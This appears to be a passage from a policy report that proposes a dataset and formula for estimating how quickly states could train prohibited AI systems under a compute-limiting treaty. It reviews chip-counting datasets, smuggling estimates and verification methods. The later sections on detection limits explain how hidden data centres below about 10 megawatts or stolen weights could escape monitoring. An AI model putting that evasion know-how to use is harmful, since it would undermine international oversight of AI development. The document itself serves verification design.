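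A state often doesn't need to steal a model, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Closed models' weights stay on their developers' servers, but Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, any state with enough chips to run a large model can have one roughly as capable as the leaders had four months earlier. The state's own engineers and data centres make almost no difference to that delay.

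An index that measures how soon a state could match existing systems would be nearly useless as long as companies keep publishing strong models. Nearly every state would get the same score, so Japan and Peru, for example, could be tied, and the score would mainly reflect the companies' release policies.

An index that measures the time to build a system more capable than any in existence does not have this problem, because there is nothing yet to copy. Copying still affects the starting point, because a state that has downloaded a strong model can begin with post-training and use the model's output as training data. The coder would need to record which models each state can obtain, and give one time for building a system and another for copying it. When no copy is available, the copying time should be left blank, because the chance of stealing one depends on the skill of spies and on security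 that companies do not fully disclose.

It is also very hard to establish that a state does not have a model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Developers normally keep many copies of a model on different chips during training and save earlier versions, so a government could honestly delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that none remained. Inspectors looking for Iran's missing uranium know how much they are looking for, but they would have no such figure for copies of a model. A coder could record that a government says it has deleted a model, with the date, but could not safely enter a zero for possession.

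These problems are a good reason to measure breakout capacity before anyone builds the prohibited system. Once it exists, other governments mainly need to know who has a copy and enough chips to run it. Barnett thinks finding out would require monitoring even small clusters.

### Who holds the means

Governments controlled, or could at least direct, most of the plants in the Nuclear Latency dataset. In AI, companies own most of the leading models and large data centres, so a government that decides to break out may first have to persuade or compel those companies to cooperate.

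The draft treaty deals with this by making each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. Fuhrmann and Tkach's rule for jointly owned plants suggests counting a data centre towards the country where it stands, because the government there can seize it or cut its power. But a developer can rent chips in another country and use them from home. Barnett favours more of this renting because it keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can track. The index should list chips rented abroad in a separate column, since the host state could withdraw access during a breakout.

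A government that seizes a data centre may not have the people to run it well. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier research. Some of them might leave or refuse to cooperate. There are too few precedents to estimate reliably how many weeks this step would take. An index could report who owns the chips and whether the law lets the government requisition them, and let users add their own estimate of the delay.

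Companies could also pass a limit without any decision by their government, which would leave no decision to count breakout time from. The coder could count from the start of the prohibited run instead, though outsiders might learn of it only later.

### One index or several

The choice of event can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose State A has 10,000 H100s and no strong model, while State B has 100 H100s and a copy of the best model. The times below are scaled from MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 chips, again assuming full speed.

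| Event | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 117 days |
| New training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 117 days | 32 years |
| Running a system as good as the best existing one | Unknown, unless it can get a copy | At once |

State A is far ahead on training, but State B is ahead on what it can do immediately, so no single number could describe both states fairly.

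A fixed amount of compute is the best choice for the main column, because coders in different countries could agree on it and earlier years would remain comparable. MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP is too low to be the only milestone. Every state with a large data centre could reach it within days, so the leading states would be almost tied. Adding 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would separate them. The milestones should also stay the same if a treaty's limits change. MIRI's draft treaty would allow the head of its technical body to change a compute limit immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk. If the index were tied to the legal limit, every state's breakout time would then change immediately, even if no state had gained or lost any chips.

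## Data that exist on national AI capacity

To work out how quickly a country could reach 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP, a coder first needs to know how many AI chips the country could use. Several groups have tried to count chips from public sources, though none set out to measure breakout.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, listed about 500 clusters of AI chips that began operating between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI hosts that dataset and has since built a separate list of data centres. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, mapped where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, covers only China but is meant to include every chip there.

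| | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI's data centres | Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu | ChinaTalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | A cluster on one campus | Nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator | A company's cloud region | A country's stock of chips |
| Coverage | 10–20% of world AI computing power, March 2025 | About 45%, November 2026 | Companies with about 70% of the public cloud market | All of China's chips, in principle |
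| Sources | Web searches, announcements, older lists | Satellite images, permits, company statements | A census of cloud regions | Chip sales, company filings, smuggling cases |
| Updates | Ended | Continuing | Occasional | None |
| Secrecy | Hides the names of Chinese clusters | Looks for sites from above, but often cannot identify the user | Leaves out private clusters | Gives wide ranges |
| Public access | Free, except for full Chinese data | Free | Published study | Free article and code |

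### Clusters found by web search

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day periods from January 2019 to March 2025. They also ran a search for each country and year. The results came from more than 20,000 websites. They used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible clusters for people to check. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

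To qualify, a cluster needed at least 1 per cent of the computing power of the leading cluster at the time. This works for a study of the largest systems, but it would cause problems in a breakout index because the threshold keeps rising. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a cluster of about 2,000 similar chips could qualify. The largest site in November 2026 would raise the threshold to almost 15,000. The rule would then leave out a country whose only cluster had 10,000 H100s, even though that cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

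Epoch AI grades each entry on how likely the cluster is to exist roughly as described. For example, it grades a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus "Unlikely". Pilz and colleagues used only "Confirmed" and "Likely" entries. They began with 825 entries and kept 470, but dropped only 15 for low certainty. Most of the other excluded entries were planned clusters, possible duplicates or systems that were too small.

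Epoch AI grades how certain it is about each AI cluster. Fuhrmann and Tkach's two-source rule for nuclear plants has no such grades, so a barely documented plant looks as certain as a well-known one. But the AI grade combines doubt about whether a cluster exists with doubt about its size. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says coders may lower the grade when they have to guess missing details such as the type of chip, so a data centre that clearly exists could get the same grade as one that is only rumoured.

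Epoch AI's dataset tracks upgraded clusters better than the nuclear dataset tracks moved centrifuges. When an owner substantially expands a cluster, Epoch AI adds a new row and links it to the old one, so users can avoid counting the same chips twice. Start dates are less reliable because the coder by default enters the first date on which a source confirmed that the cluster was working, which is often a few months after it actually started.

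The low coverage is also uneven. Pilz and colleagues found 43 per cent of Meta's estimated computing power, 10 per cent of Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. They still think the national shares are about right, partly because their coverage of China was similar to their coverage of the United States. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data and China about 15 per cent.

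Changes from year to year are harder to trust. China's share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether the rise was real. Estimates for small countries are even less reliable. The clusters found in the whole European Union totalled only 50,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power), so one missed cluster of 25,000 would raise the total by half.

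The gap between the United States and China also depends on the unit of computing power. American clusters were a little under five times as powerful as Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training, but nearly eight times as powerful in H100-equivalents (850,000 against 110,000). H100-equivalents are based on each chip's fastest format, and an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Chinese clusters probably contain more chips that lack this faster mode. If an index does not specify the format, a country's score could therefore change by more than half without any change in its hardware.

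Capacity figures also go out of date quickly. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs doubled annually. More chips and better chips each contributed about half of the performance growth. If a country's capacity grew as fast as the performance of these clusters, a six-month-old figure would be more than a third too low.

Anyone can download the data, but the public file leaves out the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit. An entry of 10,000 chips could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had removed information or been replaced with malware. Their reason is good, but other researchers cannot easily check the rows that would matter most in an agreement between the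 United States and China.

Epoch AI now calls this dataset deprecated and sends users to its data-centre listing. A coder cannot simply join the two into one series, because a data centre in the newer listing may contain several buildings whose chips are not networked together.

### Data centres seen from above

The newer listing covers 99 data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100 chips.

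Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts reach such figures. They usually learn of a site from news or company announcements, then use satellite images to follow its construction and identify its cooling equipment. Computers turn electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to how much power they can use. At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity.

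The analysts then estimate the number of chips from the power. If the owner has not said which chips it uses, they assume it installed what it had been buying about three months earlier. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but guessing the chip type adds error. The method also depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Analysts once mistook a different kind of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model does not work for them.

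Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates each building at the Inner Mongolia site separately. A national index could use these dates.

| Date | Buildings working | H100-equivalents | Power for computers | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW | Finished building, moving fans |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW | Moving fans, parked cars |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW | Moving fans |
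| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW | Local government notice of completion |

The time needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at Horinger fell from about two months in June 2025 to about two weeks in August 2026, if Huawei's chips run at full speed and work together as well as H100s. Both assumptions are generous, but the fourfold improvement holds if they overstate performance by the same factor on both dates. A count of working sites would not show this improvement, because it would give China a 1 for Horinger on all four dates.

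Power alone would have been a misleading measure, because Horinger has about 14 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 5.5 per cent of its computing capacity. Its chips do less computation per watt. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's share of computing capacity at 7 per cent, so it must have used a different estimate for at least one of the sites. The estimates in the listing change often, so anyone using it should save a dated copy.

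Epoch AI estimates that the listing covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. A year earlier it had covered about 15 per cent. The difference between a country's totals in the two versions would therefore reflect both new construction and existing sites that analysts had only just found. The building dates in the latest file help a coder reconstruct what existed in 2025, but reconstructing what outsiders knew then requires the older file.

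Most of the sites in Epoch AI's listing are in the United States. Epoch AI includes smaller sites in other countries to balance this, so site counts are a poor way to compare countries. The listing also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a competing model that also uses satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm sells access to this model, so other researchers could not freely check an index built on it.

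### Location, owner, chip-maker and user

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. They studied nine cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, or groups of large connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips. Only 24 of those countries had the equipment to train AI models.

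These figures do not show how many chips each region has, so a country with a small region looks the same as one with a large region. They also leave out clusters that companies reserve for their own use. The study is more useful because it separates territory, ownership and supply. If Alibaba ran a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, it would count as Malaysian by location, Chinese by owner and American by chip-maker.

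An index of breakout capacity also needs to record who uses each cluster. ChinaTalk describes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance. If Oracle owns the hardware and ByteDance rents it, the site is Malaysian, the owner is American and the user is Chinese. If the chips also come from Nvidia, none of the answers to the study's three questions would link the cluster to China.

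In a breakout, China might be able to use the chips only until Malaysia seized the building or the American government ordered Oracle to cut ByteDance off. That could be long enough if ByteDance needed three weeks to finish a training run and the two governments took a month to notice.

Epoch AI says that rental arrangements for particular data centres are often secret, so coders will have to leave the user field blank for many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) partly makes up for this by estimating the total computing power used by five leading developers.

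### How many chips China can use

Another approach is to count chips instead of buildings. ChinaTalk did this for China by combining sales data with estimates of smuggling and foreign rentals.

| How China gets the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
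| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had produced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and, because it measures ownership, rented ones. The two estimates may be compatible, but taken alone they give very different impressions of China's position.

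The largest entry is also the least certain, because the four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power served Chinese firms. ChinaTalk instead used a simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The article suggests that Chinese developers probably cannot use rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data overseas. A reader objected that distance should not prevent training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are the more likely obstacle. The reader seems right about distance, because most of the communication in a training run is between chips in the same cluster. A government determined to break out could also waive its own limits on exporting data.

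Smuggling estimates start from known cases and try to allow for undetected ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, modeled possible outcomes rather than counting confirmed cases, and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when it added one newly reported case, an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

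Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Trade statistics offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. The gap is large, but it does not prove smuggling, because customs offices sometimes record the same goods differently.

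Even world totals can be wrong by as much as a country's share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a mistake, corrected in April 2026, that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total. The error was about 5 per cent of the total, roughly the share that Epoch AI had attributed to all Chinese companies combined.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work and also got about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The article says that this estimate involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. A Chinese official has reportedly claimed a total of 1.59 million petaFLOP per second for the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it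 equals only half as many.

H100-equivalents also don't show how chips differ in what they do well. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That may be fair for training, but ChinaTalk argues that an H20 can be better than an H100 for running a finished model because it has so much fast memory. An index that converts all chips to H100s would therefore understate how widely China could use a model it had copied.

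### Composite indices

Several organizations give each country a single score for AI, in indices such as Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index.

| Index | Countries | What goes into the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, 2024 | 36 | Research, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy, public opinion, infrastructure |
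| Tortoise, 2024 | 83 | Talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial activity, government strategy |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | 188 | Government, technology sector, data and infrastructure |
| IMF, 2023 data | 174 | Digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, regulation and ethics |

Tortoise ranked the United States first in 2024 and China second. The IMF put Singapore first, Denmark second and the United States third, with China outside the top 25. The rankings differ mainly because the IMF measured how well an economy could adopt AI and cope with its effects. Denmark may well be better prepared than China in that sense, but the clusters that Pilz and colleagues found in the European Union together had less than half the computing power of those they found in China.

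Tortoise's ranking looks closer to what a treaty negotiator would want, but it combines computing power with government strategy and commercial activity. A country could gain points by publishing an AI plan without acquiring any chips, much as countries earned points for television factories in the old nuclear indices. Stanford's tool lets users change the weights, which helps if they care mostly about infrastructure, but the result is still a relative score that can't be converted into a breakout time in days or weeks.

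These indices cover small countries better than the lists of clusters do, so, like the industrial proxies, they might help predict which countries will later build large data centres.

### What companies disclose

The compute used to train a country's existing models would show what its developers have already done, not just what its chip count suggests they could do, but outsiders often cannot calculate it for closed models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information on the hardware used for at least 40 per cent of top models, and notes that Epoch AI reports training hardware for only 38 per cent of the closed models in its database. Without knowing the type and number of chips and the length of the run, someone scoring countries for an index has little basis for estimating the training compute of a closed frontier model released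 in 2026. Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a cluster in their data.

Governments could require companies to supply the missing figures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. These reports would have started a chip register, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but it does not create a public list of who owns the chips.

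Rented chips need a different rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. ChinaTalk calls for the government to put that rule into effect and supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend American export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require reports on both the largest clusters and each company's total infrastructure. The second requirement matters for breakout because a company can own many chips while keeping each cluster below the reporting threshold. The threshold in Biden's order equaled roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format, far above the 16 in MIRI's draft treaty.

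## A codebook for national AI breakout capacity

No standard codebook for AI breakout capacity exists, so the rules below are a proposal. They are based on the coding choices that worked or failed in the nuclear datasets, and on what researchers already know how to record about AI chips.

### One row per data centre per quarter

Each row would describe one data centre in one quarter. Data centres are a good unit because outsiders can find them. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large clusters are easier to monitor than the data and algorithms that go into a model.

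Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometres apart. A codebook should make 10 kilometres a firm limit, so that two coders looking at the same campus draw the same boundary. It also needs a field for whether the buildings are networked together, because a large training run depends on that.

Yearly data would be too coarse. Even for nuclear capacity, they obscure what happened to Iran's enrichment plants during 2025, and AI capacity changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it more than triples in a year but grows by only about a third in a quarter.

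| Field | What the coder enters | Nuclear coding choice behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Number of each type, and the total in H100-equivalents | Three size classes hid large differences in output |
| Power | Megawatts available to the computers | Nuclear plants had no second measure of size to check the first |
| Territory | The state where the buildings stand | Giving each jointly owned plant to its host state avoided double counting |
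| Owner, operator and user | Name and home country of each | A yes-or-no column for multinational ownership hid who the partners were |
| Who could commandeer it | Every government with the legal power to seize the chips or cut them off | The military column recorded a plant's purpose, which could change, and had no dates |
| First operation | The quarter when the first chips ran, with the start of construction in its own column | Separate dates let users choose between two definitions of latency |
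| First public report | Date of the earliest public source | Without discovery dates, nobody could tell when rivals learned of Natanz |
| Sources | An archived copy for every value | Coders kept their sources on coding sheets, away from the public file |
| Confidence | A grade for whether the site exists, and a range for its size | Ambiguity flags let users leave out doubtful entries |

The sources field would take little effort to fill in and would save later researchers a lot of work. *nl_1.2_df* lists 20 columns for the nuclear data, including three for ambiguous evidence but none for sources, so anyone who doubts the opening date of an Argentine plant has to repeat the search.

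The commandeering field is harder to fill in. For the cluster in Johor that ByteDance apparently rents from Oracle, the coder would enter Malaysia and the United States, and list China only as the user's home country. The coder would look up what each government's laws allow, and would not have to guess what that government would do in a crisis.

Coders often won't know who the user is, but they can rate their confidence in each guess, as Epoch AI does in its record for a Google site in Omaha.

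Blanks in the nuclear file are ambiguous, so an AI file should have separate codes for "has not happened", "unknown" and "damaged", and should record the date of the last check. If an owner moves chips to another building, the coder should link the two rows to avoid counting the same chips twice, as happened with Iran's relocated enrichment work.

Epoch AI's records already contain many of these fields. The table compares Epoch AI's entry for Horinger with Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

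| | Huawei Horinger | Google Omaha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 199,000 |
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 237 MW |
| Chip types | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Four types of Google's own chips |
| Territory | China | United States |
| Chip owner | Huawei | Google |
| User | Not recorded here | Google DeepMind ("speculative") |
| Main evidence | Satellite images, company disclosures | Satellite images, regulatory filings |
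| Forecast | 141,000 in early 2028 | 904,000 in mid-2028 |

The forecasts belong in a separate file, so that nobody counts planned chips as working ones.

### Facts about the whole state

The nuclear dataset has no place for facts that do not belong to any one building, so it leaves out Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

Model weights are the AI equivalent of that stock. For each state, the coder would list the strongest models that its companies or government have trained, downloaded or reportedly stolen, with a date and a source. The lowest entry should be "none known", because nobody can verify that a state has no copy.

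To measure skilled teams, the coder could count organizations in the state that have completed a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in the past three years, since this records work people have done. Counting computer science graduates instead would repeat Meyer's mistake of treating a car industry as evidence that a state has explosives specialists. The count of organizations would still miss a good team that has just left one company to start another.

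Chip supply is the number of H100-equivalents the state could make or legally import in the next year. The nuclear file records whether a state had foreign help with a plant, but not whether the state could have continued without that help. China's chip supply depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The coder should therefore update this field every year and record what limits production.

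The "monitoring accepted" field would list the sites inspectors can enter, the date access began and the date of the last visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. The field will be nearly empty until something like that exists.

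Monitored chips should still count toward breakout capacity, just as Iran's inspected centrifuges did. This matters for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-China deal that slows AI development but lets the number of chips keep growing. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* describes Tom Davidson's criticism that this growth would add "dry tinder", because if the rules broke down, developers could quickly turn the extra chips to the research the deal had restricted.

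A last field should record chips that a state's companies have bought but that coders cannot trace to any building, since a file containing only data centres would omit them. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

An item-response model could merge the state-level fields into one score, but the score would have no unit of time. The fields are more useful as separate columns.

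### The breakout formula

The main calculation resembles the one for enriched uranium, with the work remaining divided by the speed of the machines:

Breakout time = preparation time + C / (N × p × u × s)

C is the training compute needed, in FLOP. N is the number of chips in H100-equivalents, and p is the number of operations each can perform per second. u is utilization, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in a real training run, and s is the share of those chips that the state can gather for the run. Preparation time covers everything before training starts, such as taking control of the chips, connecting them and finding people to run them.

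Suppose that C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, p is 10¹⁵, u is 0.4, s is 1 and the state needs no preparation. A state with 200,000 chips can then perform 8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and reach C in 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. A state with 20,000 chips needs about 723 days, and a state with 2,000 needs about 20 years.

The inputs are only illustrative. C is half of 10²⁷ FLOP, the strictest limit in two of the four treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares. Both proposals would ban runs above that limit. The utilization is slightly lower than the 50 per cent that Scher and colleagues assumed. The number of chips is modest by current standards, since the Omaha site alone has about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in less than two weeks.

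The value of p must match the unit used for N. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. The 10¹⁵ in the example is close to an H100's 16-bit speed. Switching to the 8-bit figure would cut 72 days to about 37 with the same number of chips.

Utilization should vary by chip type. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, which probably makes the chips slower in practice. Horinger would need 179 days for the run at a utilization of 0.4, and 238 days at 0.3.

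### When waiting is faster

The formula treats C as fixed, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the state with 20,000 chips can wait a year and then finish in 241 days. The total of 606 days is almost four months shorter than if it had started immediately.

If the requirement falls threefold a year, the state would finish soonest by starting when the run would take 332 days, rather than after waiting exactly a year. The requirement falls by about 0.3 per cent a day, so each day of waiting shortens the run by more than a day as long as the run would take more than 332 days. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, the best time to start is when the run would take 365 / ln k days.

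The table gives the shortest total time, including any wait, for several of the published rates.

| Annual fall in compute needed | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72 days | 723 days | 19.8 years |
| 2.2-fold | 72 days | 670 days | 4.8 years |
| 3-fold | 72 days | 591 days | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold | 72 days | 399 days | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 72 days | 276 days | 1.3 years |

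Waiting greatly helps the state with the fewest chips but never helps the state with the most. An index that held C constant would therefore make weak states look much further from breakout than they are. The calculation assumes that each state learns of better methods as soon as anyone else does, which might be wrong if an agreement restricted research. It also assumes that each state's chip count stays constant, although a state that waited three years would probably buy more.

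A state can wait without breaking any rule, so if the state with 20,000 chips waits a year before starting its run, other governments have only the 241 days of the run in which to catch it. The index should therefore publish the length of the run separately from the time since the decision, especially since outsiders may never be able to date the decision.

### Reporting ranges

Nobody knows C precisely, and s depends on how many companies would cooperate and how many data centres the state could link together. The next table therefore varies both. Each cell gives a shorter time, for a state that gathers all its chips, and a longer time, for one that gathers a quarter of them. The times include no waiting or preparation.

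| Training compute needed | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 14–58 days | 145–579 days | 4–16 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 72–289 days | 2–8 years | 20–79 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 145–579 days | 4–16 years | 40–159 years |

Across the table, the state with 200,000 chips needs between 14 and 579 days, and the state with 20,000 needs between 145 days and 16 years. These ranges overlap, but the ranking is not in doubt, because both states need the same C and an error in it lengthens or shortens both times together. In every row, the state with more chips is faster using a quarter of them than the other state is using all of its own.

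Preparation time could change that. Suppose C is 5 × 10²⁶, and the larger state can gather only a quarter of its chips after a 15-month legal fight with the companies that own them. It would then finish about three weeks after a smaller state that already had 20,000 chips in a government cluster. The index should therefore publish the run time and let users add their own estimate of preparation time.

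### What a copied model does to the ranking

A state that has a copy of a strong model can start from that model. MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training to a tenth of its limit on new training, so a tenth is a reasonable example value.

| Route | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new model | 72 days | 723 days | 19.8 years |
| Improve a copied model with a tenth of the compute | 7 days | 72 days | 723 days |
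| Run a copy of the finished system | Time needed to get the copy | Time needed to get the copy | Time needed to get the copy |

If only the state with 20,000 chips has the strong model, it matches the state with ten times as many. If the state with 2,000 chips steals the finished system, it moves from last place to first. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that copying the weights would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, so the outcome could depend on one employee or one badly protected server.

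This is why the index should report the routes separately. The larger states would still have an advantage after a theft because they could run many more copies at once.

### Data centres nobody has declared

All of these times depend on N, and coders can count only the chips they know about. For data centres that nobody has tried to hide, *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

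The figure comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Joshua Clymer, who built the program, found that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, but the pattern has a physical explanation. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while a site with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hospital or a supermarket.

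Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider undersea sites a less likely way to evade an agreement than disguised or underground sites on land.

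Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. At 40 per cent utilization, a site of that size would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so satellites alone could not enforce that limit. The same site would take four years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give whistleblowers and spies plenty of time to expose it.

That margin would shrink quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues and the compute requirement falls to a third each year, a 10-megawatt site built three years from now could reach the same capability in about two weeks.

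Sales records offer another way to look for hidden capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If an agreement also required tracking every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to find the hidden stock only once.

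Inspectors could combine these methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialized components, and inspecting suspicious sites that satellites find. It also borrows design information verification from the IAEA. For AI, inspectors would check that data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters.

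The AI Futures Project has estimated that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. Out of 20 million chips, that share would be 20,000 to 280,000, enough to complete the example run in two years at the low end or 52 days at the high end. The estimate is for a future date when the world would have many more chips, and the project's members disagreed about it.

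A column for possible hidden chips would therefore matter most for states with low scores, since an estimate based only on known chips could badly overstate their breakout time. Adding 20,000 hidden chips to a known stock of 200,000 shortens breakout time from 72 days to 66, but adding them to a stock of 2,000 shortens it from 20 years to less than two.

### Tests before anyone relies on it

Before publishing a score, the maintainers should give two coders the same sites and compare their answers. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose each coder records a private owner for 90 of 100 sites and a state owner for the other ten. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still match on about 82 sites. Matching on 91 would be only half of the possible improvement over chance. That is a score of 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure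 of agreement, and it would be too low for a field as basic as ownership.

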